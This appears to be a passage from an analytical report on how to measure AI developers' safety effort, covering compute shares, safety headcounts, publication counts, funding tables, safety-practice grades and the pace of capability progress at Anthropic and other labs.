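The 6% figure so far covers only one week, which is a short sample because a big training run can start or stop in any week. That week ended the day before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the figure shows how Anthropic divided its research compute before the summer's incidents led it to move staff to safety. The company says it will publish these measures regularly and plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. It says it included compute because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the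 speed of AI development*).

Even keeping safety's share of research compute constant would require a large increase in safety compute. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. If research compute grew at the same rate, safety compute had to nearly quadruple in a year to keep its share.

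### Counting people

No developer publishes a count of its safety staff. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column from March, uses a count by Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm. According to Mint, which also ran the column, Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%.

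The count could be too low or too high. Glass.ai must have missed some people whose profiles don't mention safety. But it also counted fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, who earn rewards for reporting flaws. Some of them may not be employees, which would make 3.4% too high. Its definition of safety was also broad, covering security and harm to users' mental health as well as alignment.

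OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic objected that the numbers were too low, but none supplied better ones. xAI didn't reply. Anthropic said that 119, its share of the 373, "materially understates" how many employees work on reducing risks, because every key team does safety work.

Nobody has repeated the count on a published schedule, so it can't show a trend. Anthropic's later transfers suggest how quickly it can change. If the count of 119 was right and everybody stayed, the roughly 250 people transferred in August and November would bring Anthropic's safety staff to about 370, or 7% of its employees. Once training resumes, Glass.ai could repeat the same search to see how many of those people still have safety jobs.

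### Counting publications

The estimate that 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety comes from the 2024 *Science* article that proposed the one-third share. Growiec and Prettner reused that estimate in 2026 rather than making a new one. It may be out of date, because a good deal has happened in AI research since 2024.

Publication counts also leave out much of frontier developers' capability research, because the developers keep it secret. If they kept more of it secret, safety's share of published papers would rise even if nobody did any more safety research. Counts give a short workshop paper the same weight as one that took three years.

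A proper update would take papers from both years, hide the dates, and have the same people or the same AI system classify them all. The samples need to be large. If safety's share had risen from 2% to 3%, samples of 1,000 papers from each year would contain about 20 and 30 safety papers, and chance could easily produce a gap of ten. With 10,000 papers from each year, the counts would be about 200 and 300, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large. Few people would read 20,000 papers, so an AI system could classify them while people check a sample of its decisions.

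### Worldwide money

Money is the one measure for which several large sources have figures for two years, although the 2026 figures are mostly forecasts.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's commitments | $351 million | $1 billion expected |
| Grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences | $40 million | $46 million expected |
| The British and US testing institutes | $98 million | $98 million |
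| Total safety money in this table | $489 million | $1.14 billion |
| Capital spending at the four big companies | $410 billion | $725 billion planned |
| Capital spending per dollar of safety money | $840 | $630 |

(The grants row counts 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money as AI-related in both years and uses the middle of its 2026 forecast. The institutes' row converts pounds at $1.33 and uses the same annual budgets for both years.)

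By this count, safety funding from outside the developers more than kept pace with capital spending. It grew by about 130%, while capital spending grew by 77%. Almost all of the increase came from one funder, Coefficient Giving. Without it, the total rose only from $138 million to $144 million, or about 4%. These funding figures are commitments, and yearly payments probably rose more slowly.

The table leaves out the developers' own spending, which may be larger than everything in it. Anthropic's safety compute is the only part that anyone can estimate from disclosed figures. If between half and 70% of its compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to research, and 6% of that went to safety, as in July, its safety compute came to about $270 million to $375 million, or $540 million to $750 million a year. That is more than all the outside money in the table for 2025. The estimate applies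 the July percentage to the preceding six months, and the research portion is a guess.

Worldwide safety spending for 2026 is roughly $2.3 billion. About $1.4 billion of this is outside money, including the OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants and Macroscopic's forecast giving, though some of the resilience grants have little to do with AI models. Another $0.4 billion would pay Glass.ai's 373 people, assuming each costs $1 million a year. The rest is the lower estimate for Anthropic's safety compute, and the total excludes other companies' safety compute.

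The estimate is higher if the other large developers used the same fraction of their compute for safety as Anthropic did. Epoch AI's figures imply that the top five together had about six times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. At the upper estimate for Anthropic, their combined safety compute would cost $4.5 billion, and the worldwide total would be $6.3 billion.

Capital spending at the four companies would then be about 115 to 315 times safety spending. The lower ratio probably understates the gap, because it assumes that every developer matches Anthropic's share, and there is little sign of that. Narrowing the range much would require disclosures from two or three more companies.

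Outsiders can at least estimate companies' total compute without their help. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* announces regular estimates of the compute that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) use for research, training and serving customers. If a developer published the chip-hours it uses for safety, anyone could calculate safety's share of the estimated total and check whether the percentage the company reports is plausible.

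### Grades for safety practices

A company can put more money, staff and compute into safety without making its systems any safer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to measuring results. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators. The experts worked from public documents and the companies' survey answers, and the institute averaged their grades.

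The summary scorecard from the Future of Life Institute gives these results:

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score out of 4.3 | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
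| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

Of the eight companies with two grades, the grade fell for four, stayed the same for three and rose for one. But a tiny difference in score can change the letter. OpenAI missed a C+, which starts at 2.3, by 0.02 points. Each expert also chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

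The grades mostly reflect what companies promise, test and disclose, so a company that publishes more can score higher without having fewer failures. The evidence ends on June 3, 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face and the pauses and staff transfers that followed.

The index is more persuasive on broken promises, because readers can compare the old and new policies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger limit. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. The panel also found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Glass.ai had included xAI among the four developers it counted in March, so a combined total can hide a company that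 contributes very little.

Anthropic has also started measuring its own progress against its charter. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) starts with whether anyone has solved the technical problems of AI safety. The company plans to publish such a report every year, which will eventually let readers compare results over time. But Anthropic defines success for itself, so readers will need to check whether the definitions change from one year to the next.

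### How fast capability is moving

Capability has a much better measure. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on benchmark scores. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that these scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Even the low end of the 95% confidence interval (1.5 to 2.8) is a large acceleration.

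Outsiders can't fully check whether safety effort keeps pace with capability. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports a response from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the company's heavy redactions make the work harder for others to check. He promised a separate analysis from Anthropic and new safety and security steps.

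There is no comparable index for safety research, so it is much harder to tell whether it has sped up too. A steady 6% share of compute would be reassuring if better AI tools helped safety research as much as capability research. If they help capability research more, because researchers can quickly test their ideas on benchmarks, safety could fall behind even while its share stayed the same.

The cause of the acceleration therefore matters. METR attributes most of it to AI helping with research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts METR's estimate at 80% but argues that AI accounts for less than half once you include growth in the compute available for experiments.

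Tadepalli borrows a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labor includes work done by AI. If AI doubles the labor and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If compute for experiments doubles too, the factor is 2. On this view, researchers with twice as many ideas need more chips to test them, so a company has good reason to buy labor and compute together.

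If the formula also describes safety research, giving safety teams better AI tools without more compute would produce only part of the same speedup. To get all of it, a developer would have to increase the safety teams' compute along with everyone else's. But the exponents are assumptions about capability research, and some safety work needs far fewer chips.

### Safety work spread across every team

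Anthropic's main defence of its staff numbers is that safety isn't confined to one department. This has some merit, since an engineer who limits an agent's access to a database may prevent more harm than a researcher with "safety" in her job title. A separate safety team is also easier to ignore, as happened to OpenAI's superalignment team.

By Glass.ai's figures, safety would reach 10% of all working time at the four developers if the roughly 10,600 other employees each spent about 7% of their time on it, or just under three hours of a 40-hour week. That is plausible, and a company could measure the actual share by asking a random sample of staff to record their hours for two weeks, then comparing those records with the code and documents the staff produced.

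Without a count of that sort, a company that did almost nothing could offer the same defence. Part-time safety work is also easier to drop when a product is late. If the company counts an engineer's safety hours, it should also subtract the hours its safety staff spend on work that mainly improves the product.

### When a small share is enough

A low share of compute could also be enough if safety work needs little of it. According to Infobae, Anthropic says safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an example from April 2026, in which nine AI agents worked in parallel on an open-ended safety problem, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing what they found. After 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute, they had closed 97% of the performance gap that the task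 measured, compared with 23% for two human researchers in a week.

$18,000 would have paid for about half a minute of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026. Important research does not always take many people. According to Olson's column, about a dozen of Google DeepMind's roughly 4,000 staff did most of the protein-folding work that won a Nobel Prize.

These examples show that a small effort can solve a well-defined problem. Nine agents can try hundreds of ideas and use a score to see which ones worked. But many of the hardest safety questions, such as whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody has tested, have no such score. Some safety work is also expensive however clever the researchers are, because it can require running a large model many times to catch a rare failure, or delaying a product that is ready to sell.

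Low cost is also a reason to do more of this research. If $18,000 buys that much progress, another $18,000 is probably well worth spending. A small share of spending shows that safety has enough money only if safety teams have run out of useful experiments, which would be surprising in a field this young.

A developer could test whether its safety budget is large enough without first deciding what percentage of compute safety should get. For three months, it could double the compute for one kind of safety work, such as searching for ways that agents escape their test environments, and leave the rest unchanged. If the extra searching found several serious problems that staff had missed, the old budget was too small. If it found only the known problems that testers had planted to check that the search worked, the company could reasonably move the extra compute to a different safety problem.
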